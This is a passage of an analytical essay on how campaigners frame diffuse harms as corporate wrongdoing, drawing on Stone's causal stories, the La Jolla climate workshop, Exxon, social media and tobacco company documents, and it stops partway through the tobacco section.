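# How Campaigners Turn Diffuse Harms into Corporate Wrongdoing: Tobacco, Oil, Social Media and AI

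## Diffuse harms and the stories told about who caused them

Since the 1990s, campaigners in the United States have blamed particular companies for several large social harms. They have accused cigarette makers, oil producers and social media firms of knowing that their products did damage, hiding what they knew and continuing to sell them. Sociologists and political scientists study such campaigns as part of wider research into how people come to see a bad condition as somebody's doing, and what they then demand. People worried about artificial intelligence have recently taken an interest in these campaigns, and some would like to make a similar accusation against AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

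Smoking is the clearest example of a harm that can be explained in two ways. Cigarettes kill several million people a year. One explanation is that many adults buy cigarettes knowing they are dangerous, enjoy smoking or find it hard to stop, and some of them die. People who explain the deaths this way usually propose warning labels, school lessons and help with quitting, all of which aim to change what smokers do. The other explanation is that manufacturers deceived the public. They learned in the 1950s that their product caused cancer, paid for research and publicity that cast doubt on the finding, and recruited new smokers as the old ones died. People who explain the deaths this way propose remedies aimed at the manufacturers, including lawsuits, damages, limits on advertising and forced publication of company files. The death toll is the same in both explanations, and a person could believe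 every factual statement in both without contradiction.

*A Framing Analysis of Consultation Submissions on the WHO Global Strategy* examined what governments, companies and charities told the World Health Organization about harmful drinking, and found that they typically attributed it to individual choice, social norms or weak regulation. Private-sector bodies blamed individual choice more often than other groups did, arguing that the harm comes from a minority who do not drink "responsibly", though no submission defined responsible drinking. In this account, people drink harmfully because they lack information or because shops offer too few drinks with little or no alcohol, and neither problem calls for a tax. Latvia's agriculture ministry and Estonia's social affairs ministry took the same line.

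A diffuse harm is damage that many actors and conditions produce together, with no single act or intention behind it. Part of the cause is often structural, meaning that a feature of markets, rules or technology would produce the harm no matter who held the positions involved. A rough way to identify structural harm is to imagine replacing the people and consider what harm would remain. A kinder chief executive of a cigarette company, for example, would still face the same shareholders, the same addicted customers, and the same rivals ready to take any sales the company gave up.

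Villain framing means presenting an identified company or group as knowingly responsible for a harm. The term applies whether or not the accusation is accurate, and some companies did what their accusers say.

### Three campaigns

The tobacco campaign is the oldest of the four. In 1964 a report by the US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer, and for the next quarter of a century most anti-smoking campaigners focused on warning smokers. In 1990 California began paying for advertisements that attacked the manufacturers. The largest manufacturers settled with 46 states in 1998, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

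In 2012, participants in a workshop at La Jolla, California, and the writer Bill McKibben, in an essay, identified the fossil fuel industry as climate campaigners' opponent. "Exxon knew" became a slogan in 2015, when the news site InsideClimate News and the *Los Angeles Times* reported on climate research that Exxon's own scientists had done in the 1970s and 1980s. Starting in 2017, American cities, counties and states sued Exxon and other oil companies over the costs of climate change.

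The case against social media took its current form in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave journalists and regulators internal research, some of it on teenagers' wellbeing. In October 2023 dozens of US states sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, alleging that it had built features to keep children hooked while assuring the public that its platforms were safe.

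Later campaigners could draw on the example of tobacco. *More Than a Message* (Dorfman, 2005) described public health workers in other fields, such as obesity, who envied tobacco control and wondered whether its tactics would work for them. Dorfman thought they might, but doubted that tactics would be enough. In Dorfman's view, campaigners also had to argue from values, which in public health meant arguing for social justice and against a market ethic that Dorfman, following an older writer, considered unfair.

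### Stone's four kinds of cause

The standard analysis of these stories is political scientist Deborah Stone's article *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, published in *Political Science Quarterly* in 1989. Stone observed that a hardship becomes a political problem only when people stop blaming fate and begin to see it as the result of human actions that can be changed. A causal story, in her terms, is an account of who or what caused a problem and whether anyone intended the result.

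Stone sorted these stories by whether somebody guided the action and whether anyone intended the consequences. This gives four categories, and smoking deaths can be explained by a story from each.

| Kind of cause | Action | Consequences | Smoking deaths told this way | Remedy that comes to mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Unguided | Unintended | Cancer strikes some people and spares others, through genes and bad luck | Treatment, sympathy |
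| Mechanical | Unguided | Intended | Nicotine keeps smokers buying with little further choice, as the product's designers planned | Redesign of the product |
| Inadvertent | Guided | Unintended | People chose to smoke, and firms to sell, without grasping the danger | Information, warnings |
| Intentional | Guided | Intended | Manufacturers knew the danger, hid it and kept selling | Damages, punishment, bans |

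The mechanical cell is the least intuitive. *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter of a public administration textbook, illustrates it with things that have no will but that humans have designed or trained to produce certain results, and with officials who apply a policy to the letter, without discretion. As an example of an intentional cause, the textbook gives cigarette manufacturers who kept selling after they received evidence of harm.

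That example does not fit the grid neatly. Manufacturers did not want their customers to die, because they would lose sales. They intended to sell cigarettes, and their files suggest that they also intended to confuse people about the science, but they foresaw the deaths and tolerated them. Strictly, a harm that someone foresees but does not want falls between the inadvertent and the intentional. Campaigners move it towards the intentional by arguing that once a company knew of the danger, carrying on was a decision to let people come to harm. This is why they say "Exxon knew", and why they value internal documents, which, unlike death counts, can prove that a company knew.

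Advocates gain a good deal by getting a harm classed as intentional. As Stone pointed out, identifying who caused a harm also identifies who may have to stop, pay or face punishment. The same story can unite scattered victims against one opponent, and it gives standing to the people who offer to fix the problem. Accused companies would rather have the harm classed as inadvertent, in which case they may only have to add a warning label, or as an accident, in which case they owe nothing.

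Few companies can claim that the harm from a product they have sold for decades is purely accidental, so many say instead that its causes are complex. *‘Nothing can be done until everything is done’* found that the alcohol, soft drink, food and gambling industries all use this argument in much the same way, each against the measure that threatened it: minimum unit pricing for alcohol, taxes on sugar, tighter regulation of gambling products. They argue that because the problem has many causes, we need perfect evidence about how to solve it, and that meanwhile any single policy is simplistic. Stone had already noticed why this is effective. When a cause is complex, there is no one to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene, so in politics it works much as an accident does.

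Not every appeal to complexity is a trick. Obesity, for example, does have many causes. But it doesn't follow that no single measure is worth taking, because a sugar tax can prevent some obesity whatever else contributes to it.

Problems do move across Stone's grid in practice, though the blame does not always end up with companies. *Measles, Media and Memory* followed measles coverage in two American newspapers. In the first years after the vaccine arrived, reporters treated the disease as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later they blamed inadvertence, by parents who did not understand vaccination and politicians who cut budgets without realising that disease would spread. In the last phase they blamed intent, and the culprits, mostly private individuals, were people who deliberately spread misinformation or believed it.

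A causal story makes some remedies feel natural to ask for, but the measles case also shows that it doesn't determine whether they are enacted. Stone considered inadvertent causes a typically liberal explanation and intentional causes a typically conservative one. Both newspapers printed both kinds, despite their different politics. As the coverage shifted toward intentional causes, and so became more conservative in Stone's sense, American vaccination policy became more liberal, with a larger federal role and wider powers to require vaccination.

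A causal story can also leave the accidental cell without naming a villain. Carnegie Council's *Accidents, with Jessie Singer* (2023), a podcast interview with Singer, who wrote *There Are No Accidents*, opens with the figure that one person in the United States dies by accident every three minutes. The host, Hilary Sutcliffe, then describes most of these deaths as predictable, and as preventable if money and power did not come first. Her story attributes the deaths to human choices, but it does not identify a person or company that campaigners could sue or picket.

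### Why movements want an opponent

The sociologist William Gamson thought that an account with no people in it would seldom move anyone to act. In *Talking Politics*, Gamson (1992) compared news commentary with working people's conversations on four issues (affirmative action, nuclear power, troubled industry and the Arab-Israeli conflict) and looked in both for three beliefs that support collective action. Agency is the sense that "we" can change the situation. Identity is the sense of who "we" are, typically against some "they" with other interests or values. An injustice frame is a way of seeing a hardship as a wrong, which arouses indignation. Gamson described this last one as "hot cognition", a term from psychology for a judgement with emotion in it, as opposed to a cool opinion about what is fair.

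An injustice frame needs someone to be indignant at, which Gamson defined as "motivated human actors who carry some of the onus" for the suffering. Without an adversary, he wrote, the target tends to remain an abstraction such as hunger, disease, poverty or war. Later scholars have mostly agreed. Polletta and Chen (2011), surveying research on how movements frame their causes, list a clear "we" and an obvious "they" among the features of successful frames. Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, found that protesters identified more with frames that blamed a specific person or organisation. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* reports the usual finding that blaming individuals provokes anger, while blaming structures provokes sympathy.

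Gamson did not think indignation was enough to make people act. The lack of a suitable frame explains, in his words, "only one part of people's quiescence". People may agree entirely with a pamphlet and still stay at home because they doubt anything will change, none of their friends are going, they have a sick child to look after or the political timing is wrong.

Gamson also thought that a concrete target could be the wrong one. Much of what shapes people's lives is abstract and hard to see, and a critic who blames "the system" may be right but leave listeners as resigned to it as they are to the weather. If the critic blames a particular person instead, listeners may overrate what that person could have done otherwise, overlook the constraints, and direct their anger at whoever is easiest to attack. Misplaced anger feels the same to them as well-placed anger. Gamson wanted frames that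 connect large forces to people who are appropriate targets because they can do something about those forces. By that standard, a campaign succeeds if it uses a tobacco executive's conduct to win a law binding every manufacturer. Getting the executive sacked achieves little if the company's rivals pick up its customers.

Saul Alinsky, a Chicago community organiser, had reached a similar view of targets two decades earlier, from practice and with fewer scruples. The last tactical rule in his *Rules for Radicals* (1971), as reproduced by Texas Politics, a University of Texas website, is "Pick the target, freeze it, personalize it, and polarize it." Organisers have to pick a target because many people share responsibility for anything in a complicated society, and each can blame someone else. They freeze the target by refusing to let it pass the blame along. They personalise it because people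 get angrier with a person than with a city department. They polarise because, in Alinsky's view, few people will act against an opponent they think is partly right. He admitted that this last step involves pretence, since the organiser treats the opponent as wholly wrong during the fight while knowing that the two sides may be only a tenth apart when they negotiate.

The Citizens Handbook, a guide for organisers that includes a version of Alinsky's rules, describes a fight in which the target was able to keep a promise it had made. Alinsky leaked word that large numbers of poor people were going to occupy the washrooms at O'Hare Airport, and the Chicago authorities quickly agreed to act on an old commitment to a neighbourhood organisation. In both Alinsky's version and the Handbook's, the rule just before the one about targets warns that a successful attack requires a constructive alternative,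 because the opponent may suddenly give in and ask what to do. That question is much harder to answer when the harm is diffuse. No oil company can grant a stable climate in the way that Chicago could keep its word, so organisers who borrow Alinsky's rule about targets need a demand that the company, or a legislature, could meet.

### Three meanings of "construct"

Critics of such campaigns sometimes say that activists have "constructed" a villain. That claim can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

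People sometimes blame a diffuse harm on someone who had nothing to do with it. In 2020, people in Britain set fire to mobile phone masts because they believed that 5G signals spread Covid-19. An accusation like this fails once someone shows that the accused didn't contribute to the harm.

Framing a harm can mean selecting one true cause among several. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, a philosophical article on lifestyle-related disease, uses a stock example: we say that lightning caused the fire, though the fire also needed oxygen. Some selection is unavoidable, because anyone who speaks has to choose what to say and what to omit (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024, *The Psychology of Framing*). Ryan and Gamson, in *Is Framing Enough*, compare an issue frame to a picture frame, which marks off part of the world and leaves other ways of thinking "out of the picture". Objecting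 that a campaigner has selected one cause is therefore a weak criticism, but it matters more when the omitted cause is the one that policy could most easily change.

Campaigners can also be accused of exaggerating how much of a harm a real contributor caused. This charge is the hardest to settle, because it requires estimating what would have happened if the company had behaved better, and because shares of causation need not add up to 100 per cent. Suppose that a product kills 100 people a year, and that honest labelling would have saved 30 of them, a heavy tax 40 and a less addictive formula 80. These figures add up to 150 because some people would have been saved by more than one of the changes. A campaigner could truthfully say that dishonest labelling caused 30 deaths, but that would not mean other factors were responsible for only the remaining 70. Saying "the company killed 100 people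 by lying" would be an exaggeration, even if the company did lie and did sell every packet.

Campaigners who focus on one culprit tend in practice to exaggerate its role, and they can do so without saying anything false. One party's responsibility for a harm need not reduce another's. If two assassins independently shoot a mayor, and either bullet would have killed her, each is fully responsible for her death. Yet *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* reports evidence that people often reason as if blame were a fixed sum, so that once they find one party responsible, they let the others off too lightly. An audience that hears an accurate account of a cigarette company's lies may then think less about retailers, or about governments that collect tobacco tax. A company that talks only about smokers' choices can rely on the same tendency.

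## How campaigners chose whom to blame

For four decades cigarette companies did not lose a case in an American court. Their lawyers argued that smokers accepted the risk and that nobody could tie a particular death to smoking. In the 1990s the companies began to lose, although the science had barely changed. On 14 and 15 June 2012 about two dozen lawyers, scientists, historians and opinion researchers met in La Jolla, California, to work out why, and whether campaigners could do the same to coal, oil and gas producers.

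*Establishing Accountability for Climate Change Damages* (Shulman, 2012) summarises what the workshop participants said. Shulman was a staff writer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that convened the workshop with the Climate Accountability Institute, so the summary is the organisers' version. It is still unusually candid, because he recorded the disagreements and attributed most of them by name.

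### Two days at La Jolla

Several of the guests had fought the tobacco companies. Sharon Eubanks had prosecuted them for the federal government under a racketeering law, and Roberta Walburn had sued them for Minnesota. Stanton Glantz, a professor of cardiology, ran the public archive of the industry's papers, and the historian Robert Proctor testified against the industry as an expert witness. The climate scientists included Myles Allen of Oxford and Claudia Tebaldi of the research group Climate Central. Matt Pawa, a lawyer, was suing Exxon and other energy companies on behalf of Kivalina, an Alaskan village that was losing its land to the sea. Daniel Yankelovich, who had long studied public opinion, and Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, came to discuss public attitudes. Nobody on the list worked for an energy company, and when participants discussed who was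 missing, they mentioned only insurers.

The tobacco veterans credited their victories mostly to internal company documents, which had shifted the focus of trials from the causes of disease to the companies' conduct. But climate lawyers first had to decide which companies to accuse. The manufacturer was the obvious defendant in cigarette cases, whereas one company digs up coal and another burns it. The organisers had put the choice between carbon "producers" and carbon "emitters" on the agenda.

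Several lawyers thought emitters, such as electricity companies, were sometimes easier targets than producers, because anyone can see that a power station puts carbon into the air. A mining company can answer that it only sold the coal. The lawyers agreed anyone suing producers would therefore need to feature evidence of a conspiracy prominently. Richard Ayres, an environmental attorney, suggested using the racketeering law that Eubanks had used. He warned that such a case was not certain to succeed, but said it would "effectively change the subject to the campaign of deception" by the coal, gas and oil companies.

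Ayres's remark explains much of what came later. A lawyer can sue an electricity company over its emissions without accusing it of dishonesty. To blame the company that supplied the fuel, a campaigner needs to allege some further wrong, and deception was the one that had worked against tobacco companies. So when campaigners chose to target fuel producers, they also portrayed them as villains.

Participants disagreed about how hard to push. Tebaldi said that convincing people a problem exists is different from getting them to act on it. "To mobilize, people often need to be outraged," she said. But when others suggested that scientists might relax their usual standard of proof when speaking to the public, she refused, and said researchers were still "far from being able to say anything definitive" about the health effects of warming.

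Yankelovich was the most worried about lawsuits. He thought the public was confused and inattentive, and that such people stop listening when the argument turns hostile. "You do not want to demonize the industry," he told the group, since the aim was to make companies more receptive to public pressure. He wanted the lawyers to wait until the public had made up its mind, which he guessed might take another three to five years. But Ayres got him to agree that a case about disinformation could shift public opinion, as it had with tobacco.

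Allen feared that too adversarial a tone would "hand a victory to the 'merchants of doubt'", because people the industry had confused would avoid the argument. Lewis Branscomb, a physicist and one of the organisers, expected campaigners to win over some oil and car companies if they kept to the facts and didn't discuss motives. Jim Hoggan, who worked in public relations, quoted the proverb that you should never fight a pig in public, because the pig likes it and onlookers soon can't tell you apart. He also proposed the bluntest accusation of the two days, that the fossil fuel companies "are engaging in a fraudulent attempt to stop the development of clean energy".

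Hoggan saw no contradiction there, and he may have been right. Nearly everyone at La Jolla agreed that the companies had misled the public and wanted some kind of legal action. They disagreed about tone and about what should come first.

Richard Heede, of the Climate Accountability Institute, had said he would love to see constructive engagement with the industry. Glantz was sceptical because he had watched the National Cancer Institute meet tobacco companies in the hope of safer cigarettes, and the companies had used the meetings to gather intelligence on health groups. But he conceded that, while tobacco companies sell nothing useful, "we do need some form of energy". He thought new firms were unlikely to replace the old ones, so somebody would eventually have to deal with the existing producers, and he did not know how to create the political conditions for that.

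The tobacco model has a serious limit when applied to oil. The anti-smoking movement would have won if every cigarette factory closed tomorrow, but closing every oil well would leave people unable to heat their homes. One of the lawyers at La Jolla saw this too, and said that campaigners had to be able to describe "something positive", an energy system with a stable climate, before choosing a strategy.

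In his conclusion, Shulman listed the use of outrage among the questions that participants had left unresolved. On the next page, however, he saw "glimmers of an emerging consensus" on combining legal action with "a narrative that creates public outrage". He added that the purpose was "not to demonize industry" but to expose the collusion and fraud that stood in the way of a sustainable future. A shortened version of the sentence, printed as a highlighted quotation, ends at "outrage" and omits this purpose.

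Critics tended to quote the shortened version. Bergkamp (2015), in *Accountability for Climate Change Damages*, quoted the phrase about outrage as a sign that the movement "seeks to manipulate public opinion". But the workshop's organisers published their plans within four months, and people who manipulate others usually hide theirs. Whether the organisers were wrong to want outrage depends mostly on whether the companies had committed the fraud.

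### An enemy for the climate movement

A month after the workshop, the writer Bill McKibben chose the same target for different reasons. His *Rolling Stone* essay, *Global Warming's Terrifying New Math* (McKibben, 2012), based its case on three numbers. Governments had agreed to keep warming below 2°C. To have a four-in-five chance of doing so, people could release about 565 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide by mid-century. Companies, and countries that behave like companies, already held reserves of coal, oil and gas that would release 2,795 billion tonnes, about five times as much. Four-fifths of that fuel had to stay in the ground, but investors valued the companies as if it would be burned.

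McKibben then reviewed what environmentalists had tried. They had asked people to change how they lived, and a 2010 poll found that four per cent of Americans had cut their use of utilities and three per cent had bought a hybrid car. They had lobbied politicians, with "the same limited success". Because nearly everyone benefits from cheap fuel, he wrote, the work had been "like trying to build a movement against yourself". He argued that rapid change would need a real movement, that "movements require enemies", and that the fossil fuel industry was now "Public Enemy Number One".

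*The New Math*, a sympathetic summary by the environmental law group Earthjustice, said more plainly that the cause had lacked "a suitable villain". McKibben's organisation, 350.org, announced in *"The Reckoning" in Rolling Stone* (2012) that much of its work over the coming year would follow from his essay.

In the essay, McKibben establishes the need for an enemy before he identifies one. This is evidence that he chose the enemy deliberately, though it doesn't show that he chose badly, since people who look for a culprit sometimes find one. The lawyers at La Jolla wanted proof of deception, but McKibben's accusation, based on his three numbers, didn't depend on it. A company that had been scrupulously honest about the climate since 1950 would hold the same reserves and plan to sell them. He quoted the writer Naomi Klein, who said that for this industry "wrecking the planet is their business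 model".

Another environmentalist replied to McKibben within days. In Resilience's *Bill McKibben is wrong* (2012), the writer, who had won a Sierra Club conservation award 33 years earlier, quoted an old Earth Day poster, "We have met the enemy and he is us". He argued that public agencies with no shareholders held ninety per cent of the oil in the ground, so a campaign against private companies was "taking aim at only 10% of the target". He also argued that customers paid the industry trillions of dollars a year, and that blaming Shell excused them from using less, which he thought was the only way to cut emissions in the few years left. He compared McKibben to George W. Bush, whose spokesman had said that the American way of life was a blessed one and that the president would not ask anyone to change it.

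McKibben has the stronger case on consumers. He had already written in the essay that people like cheap flights and will not give them up while everyone else keeps flying. In an interview with the Carnegie Council that autumn, he said that personal changes mattered but could not add up fast enough. He also said that people did not care whether their energy came from oil and would be "just as happy if it came from solar panels and windmills". The complaint about ownership is harder to answer, because a university that sells its shares in Shell has no effect on Iraq's national oil company.

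### From an industry to one company

By January 2016 some of the same people had narrowed their target to one company, Exxon. On January 8 a small group of activists met at the Manhattan office of the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity whose money came from Standard Oil, Exxon's predecessor. McKibben took part, and Pawa was listed as a recipient of the agenda.

In April the Washington Free Beacon's *Memo Shows Secret Coordination Effort Against ExxonMobil by Climate Activists, Rockefeller Fund* published details of that agenda, which the activist Kenny Bruno had drafted. The first goal was to convince the public that Exxon was a corrupt institution. Others were to "delegitimize" it as a political actor, drive investors away, and make Exxon and climate central to the 2016 election. Bruno also listed possible legal routes and asked which had the best prospects for, among other things, "creating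 scandal".

Olinga (2016) had also seen the document and quoted more of its first goal in *ExxonMobil, Rockefellers face off in climate battle*, a report for the news agency AFP. The longer quotation includes the charge that Exxon had "pushed humanity (and all creation) towards climate chaos and grave harm". The plan follows little of Yankelovich's advice, but it follows Saul Alinsky's rule for organisers almost exactly by picking one target and presenting it as wholly guilty.

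The participants did not deny the meeting. Lee Wasserman, the fund's director, told AFP that he had wanted to hear how leading advocates thought they should respond to Exxon's "outrageous conduct". McKibben said he wanted everyone to know that the company "broke every kind of moral law". An ExxonMobil spokesman called the campaign a conspiracy to misrepresent the company and tear it down.

Wasserman gave the *Wall Street Journal* another answer, quoted in *Chapter VI*, a blog post hostile to the fund. He said the campaign was about helping the public understand the urgency of climate solutions, and "It's not really about Exxon." The sociologist William Gamson had recommended something similar, using a concrete opponent to help people see a larger force. Wasserman could believe both that Exxon had behaved outrageously and that its behaviour was a good way to introduce a bigger subject, though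 a critic can read his remark as an admission that the campaign was just using Exxon.

ExxonMobil also accused the fund of paying for the journalism that had started the controversy. David Kaiser and Wasserman replied in *The New York Review of Books* that the fund and other foundations had paid for independent reporters at Columbia University's journalism school to find out what the oil companies had known. InsideClimate News also received Rockefeller money. Readers have good reason to check reporting funded this way, and they can check much of it against Exxon's own documents.

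ExxonMobil's *Appendix in Support of Exxon Mobil Corporation's Brief* (2017), which the company filed in its suit against the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts, contains the La Jolla summary, Bruno's email and Kaiser and Wasserman's article. Together, these documents are good evidence that campaigners planned whom to blame and how, though not evidence about what Exxon knew in 1977.

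### Calculating a producer's share

To accuse a producer, campaigners also needed to say how much of the harm it had caused. The Climate Accountability Institute planned to do this first, by adding up what each producer had extracted, and then to document how producers had obscured the science. Heede had spent years calculating the totals and showed early results at La Jolla. He published them in 2014 in the journal *Climatic Change*.

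His method, called source attribution, is mostly bookkeeping. An invented oil company will show how it works.

1. Find the production records. Heede used annual reports and other public sources, and counted the output of companies that a producer had absorbed. Suppose our company pumped 100 million barrels a year for 50 years.
2. Deduct what nobody burns. Some oil ends up in road surfaces, lubricants and plastics. If that is 8 per cent, 92 million barrels a year remain.
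3. Multiply by an emission factor, the amount of carbon dioxide that a unit of fuel releases when it burns. At a round 0.4 tonnes a barrel, the company's oil released 36.8 million tonnes a year, or 1.84 billion tonnes over 50 years. Heede also added emissions from the producers' own operations, such as gas that they flared or leaked.
4. Divide by the world total. Against roughly 1,450 billion tonnes of industrial emissions since 1751, the company's cumulative share is about 0.13 per cent.

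Heede did this for 90 producers of coal, oil, gas and cement, the "carbon majors", and traced to them 63 per cent of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions up to 2010. ExxonMobil's share was a little over 3 per cent. Half of the carbon majors' emissions dated from after 1985, which partly answers a worry raised at La Jolla. Some participants there thought moderate Americans would find it unfair to blame a company for emissions from before it knew that carbon dioxide was harmful.

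The division in the last step is sound, but attributing the result to the producer is a convention. Suppose a company extracts enough gas to release one tonne of carbon dioxide when burned. A power station burns it to generate about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and a driver uses all of that to charge an electric car and drive 12,500 kilometres, roughly a year's driving.

| Counting rule | Who gets the tonne | What that party could have done |
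|---|---|---|
| By extraction | Gas company | Left the gas in the ground |
| By combustion | Power station | Burned less, or captured the carbon |
| By final use | Driver | Driven less |

Each rule is consistent if an accountant applies it to everyone, but adding the three totals together counts each tonne three times. Governments mostly use the second rule to report national emissions. An accountant could also split each tonne among the parties, perhaps by profit, but chemistry does not determine their shares.

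Proctor had a similar calculation for tobacco, and he urged the group at La Jolla to keep theirs as simple. Anti-smoking activists had worked out that one person died for every million cigarettes made. Manufacturers earned about one cent of profit on each cigarette, so a company such as Philip Morris made about $10,000 for every death its products caused. The death rate is plausible. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day for 50 years smokes 365,000 in total, so the rate implies one death for every two or three lifelong smokers.

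Proctor's sum is devastating, but it would come out the same if the manufacturer had never lied. It would come out higher for a finance ministry, since in most rich countries the government takes far more than a cent in tax on each cigarette. The sum in effect uses the extraction rule, and listeners tend not to notice that other rules were possible.

Naomi Oreskes, the historian of science who helped to organise the workshop, wanted to go from calculating each company's share of carbon emissions to calculating its share of the damage: "Here's Exxon's contribution to what's happening to Key West or Venice." Allen agreed in principle but warned that the calculations were easy to get wrong. Glantz was less concerned. If campaigners blamed ExxonMobil for a foot of flooding in Key West, he said, the company would hardly want to reply that it was responsible for only half a foot. This is shrewd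 public relations, but it also means that a campaigner could publish an inflated figure without objection from the only party with the data to correct it.

Callahan and Mankin have since done the calculations properly in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (*Nature*, 2025). They ran a simple climate model with all historical emissions and again with one company's emissions removed. They translated the difference in global temperature into differences in the five hottest days of the year in each region, and used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate the income lost. The losses from 111 carbon majors together came to $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020. Chevron's part was between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion. The economic step is the most open to dispute, because it relies on a statistical relationship between heat and growth.

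Later that year Quilcaille and colleagues, also in *Nature*, examined 213 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023 and estimated how likely each would have been without particular producers' emissions. Emissions from 180 carbon majors accounted for around half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity since the late nineteenth century. The researchers judged that about a quarter of the heatwaves would have been virtually impossible without climate change. One company's emissions alone were enough to make between 16 and 53 of those heatwaves possible, depending on the company. These counts overlap heavily and can't be added together, because several companies' emissions can each be sufficient for the same heatwave.

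Both teams compared the real world with one in which a company's emissions vanish. If Chevron had stopped drilling, however, other companies would have sold some of the missing oil. The studies therefore estimate how much Chevron's fuel affected the climate, which is more than Chevron would have prevented by leaving it in the ground.

Defenders of the oil industry stress that customers burned the fuel. Campaigners can accept this and still blame producers, because more than one party can be responsible for a harm. A few dozen boards of directors are also easier to bargain with or regulate than several billion drivers. Unlike a driver filling a tank, a producer that funded doubt about the science also influenced what its customers chose.

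The better objection is that, in Heede's figures, investor-owned companies account for only 22 per cent of industrial emissions, while state-owned companies and countries' own production account for about 41 per cent. Saudi Aramco's cumulative share was almost the same as ExxonMobil's, yet no "Aramco knew" campaign took off in America. ExxonMobil had shareholders to embarrass, files that a court could demand and a head office in Texas. Campaigners have a good practical reason to target a company they can reach, but ExxonMobil's share of emissions doesn't explain why they chose it.

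### Business models and executives

Critics of social media initially had less basis for assigning blame. They had no unit of measurement comparable to a tonne of carbon, users posted most of the content, and it was unclear what had gone wrong. Near the start of *The Social Dilemma*, Netflix's 2020 documentary, an interviewer asks former employees of the big platforms to name the problem, and several struggle to answer.

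In 2013 Tristan Harris, then a designer at Google, circulated a presentation inside the company arguing that a small number of designers at a few firms were shaping how millions of people spent their attention, and that these designers had a duty to do it better. He held them responsible, rather than teenagers who lacked self-control, parents who handed over the phone, or strangers who posted lies. In 2018 he and others founded the Center for Humane Technology to campaign on the issue. Harris described a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", in which any platform that declined to exploit people's impulses would lose users to one that did.

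That structural account blames a race, not any single company. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor at Harvard Business School, put the blame on companies again. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she argued that Google had discovered how to turn records of people's behaviour into predictions it could sell to advertisers, and that Facebook had followed. In her account, both companies then had reason to collect ever more data and to steer what people did. She presented this as an invention by particular firms at a particular time, which meant that they could have acted differently and that lawmakers could still forbid it.

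The business model was a convenient target because critics could blame it without scolding users or proving that anybody meant to hurt a child. But it was hard to picture, so *The Social Dilemma* used dramatised scenes in which an actor plays three versions of a recommendation algorithm, who stand at a control desk and decide what to show a teenage boy next. Facebook complained that the film had made it a scapegoat for difficult and complex social problems. Drinks and gambling companies answer their critics in much the same way.

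Campaigners soon replaced the actor with a real person, Mark Zuckerberg. Frances Haugen pointed out to the Senate in October 2021 that he controlled more than half of the votes at Facebook and answered to nobody but himself. This made him a better target than most executives, because nobody could outvote him if he decided to make Facebook less profitable and less harmful. Shareholders can replace the head of an oil company who loses them money, and the next one will face the same pressures. At another Senate hearing, in January 2024, a senator pressed Zuckerberg to apologise to the families in the room, many of whom were holding photographs of their dead children. He stood up, turned to them and said he was sorry for what they had been through.

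## How companies were shown to have known

Zuckerberg apologised to the families without saying that his company had known its products could hurt their children, or that it had lied about it. Critics needed the company's own files to prove either claim. The lawyers at La Jolla had wanted the oil companies' files for the same reason.

Internal documents weaken the cigarette makers' old defence that smokers accepted the risk. If a manufacturer told smokers that the science was unsettled while its own scientists were describing the risk to managers, those smokers did not knowingly accept that risk. The documents also let jurors compare what executives read in private with what they told newspapers, which is easier than deciding what caused a particular tumour.

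Slogans like "Exxon knew" usually combine four separate claims, and a document that proves one may be irrelevant to the next.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What remains open even so |
|---|---|---|
| The company knew of the harm | Internal research, memos, briefings to managers | What it told everyone else |
| The company misled the public | Advertisements and testimony, compared with the files | Whether anyone believed it |
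| The deception delayed action | Polls, voting records, comparisons between countries | How much delay there would have been anyway |
| The delay caused harm | Estimates of deaths or damage with earlier action | Who should pay, and how much |

Each claim depends on the ones above it, so doubts accumulate. Suppose a reader is 95 per cent sure that a company knew, 90 per cent sure that if it knew, it misled people, 60 per cent sure that if it misled them, this delayed action, and 80 per cent sure that if action was delayed, the delay did harm. The reader should then be only about 41 per cent sure of the whole story. Company files are excellent evidence for the claims about knowledge and deception. They help least with the claims about delay and harm, which campaigners skip over when they move straight from a damning memo to a death toll.

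### Cigarette makers and nicotine

On 14 April 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies, including Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson, each told a House subcommittee under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Within a month newspapers were reporting on documents from Brown & Williamson's files. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had secretly copied thousands of pages. Someone using the name of a cartoon cigarette, Mr. Butts, also sent a box of about 4,000 pages to Stanton Glantz in San Francisco.

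The best-known document is a 1963 memo by Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. He wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. A government committee was then preparing the Surgeon General's report on smoking, and Yeaman was considering what to do about the company's nicotine research. The company did not give the research to the committee.

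Yeaman's memo is strong evidence that Brown & Williamson's leadership knew in 1963. It is weaker evidence of what Sandefur believed, because he could claim to disagree with a lawyer's opinion from thirty years before. The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury but brought no charges. They had sworn only to what they believed, so a prosecutor would have had to prove that they believed something else.

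David Kessler, who ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was looking for proof that cigarette manufacturers wanted nicotine to act on smokers as a drug. He needed to show intent because his agency's statute defines drugs to include products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine plainly affects the body, but the manufacturers said that they put it in cigarettes for taste.

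Kessler's investigators found a patent for a tobacco plant called Y-1, and then customs records of shipments from Brazil. Brown & Williamson had developed Y-1 to contain about twice the usual amount of nicotine and had used it in cigarettes sold in America. The company said Y-1 was a blending tool that let it reduce tar without losing nicotine. That explanation helped Kessler, because keeping nicotine steady while cutting tar meant the company was choosing how much nicotine its customers got.

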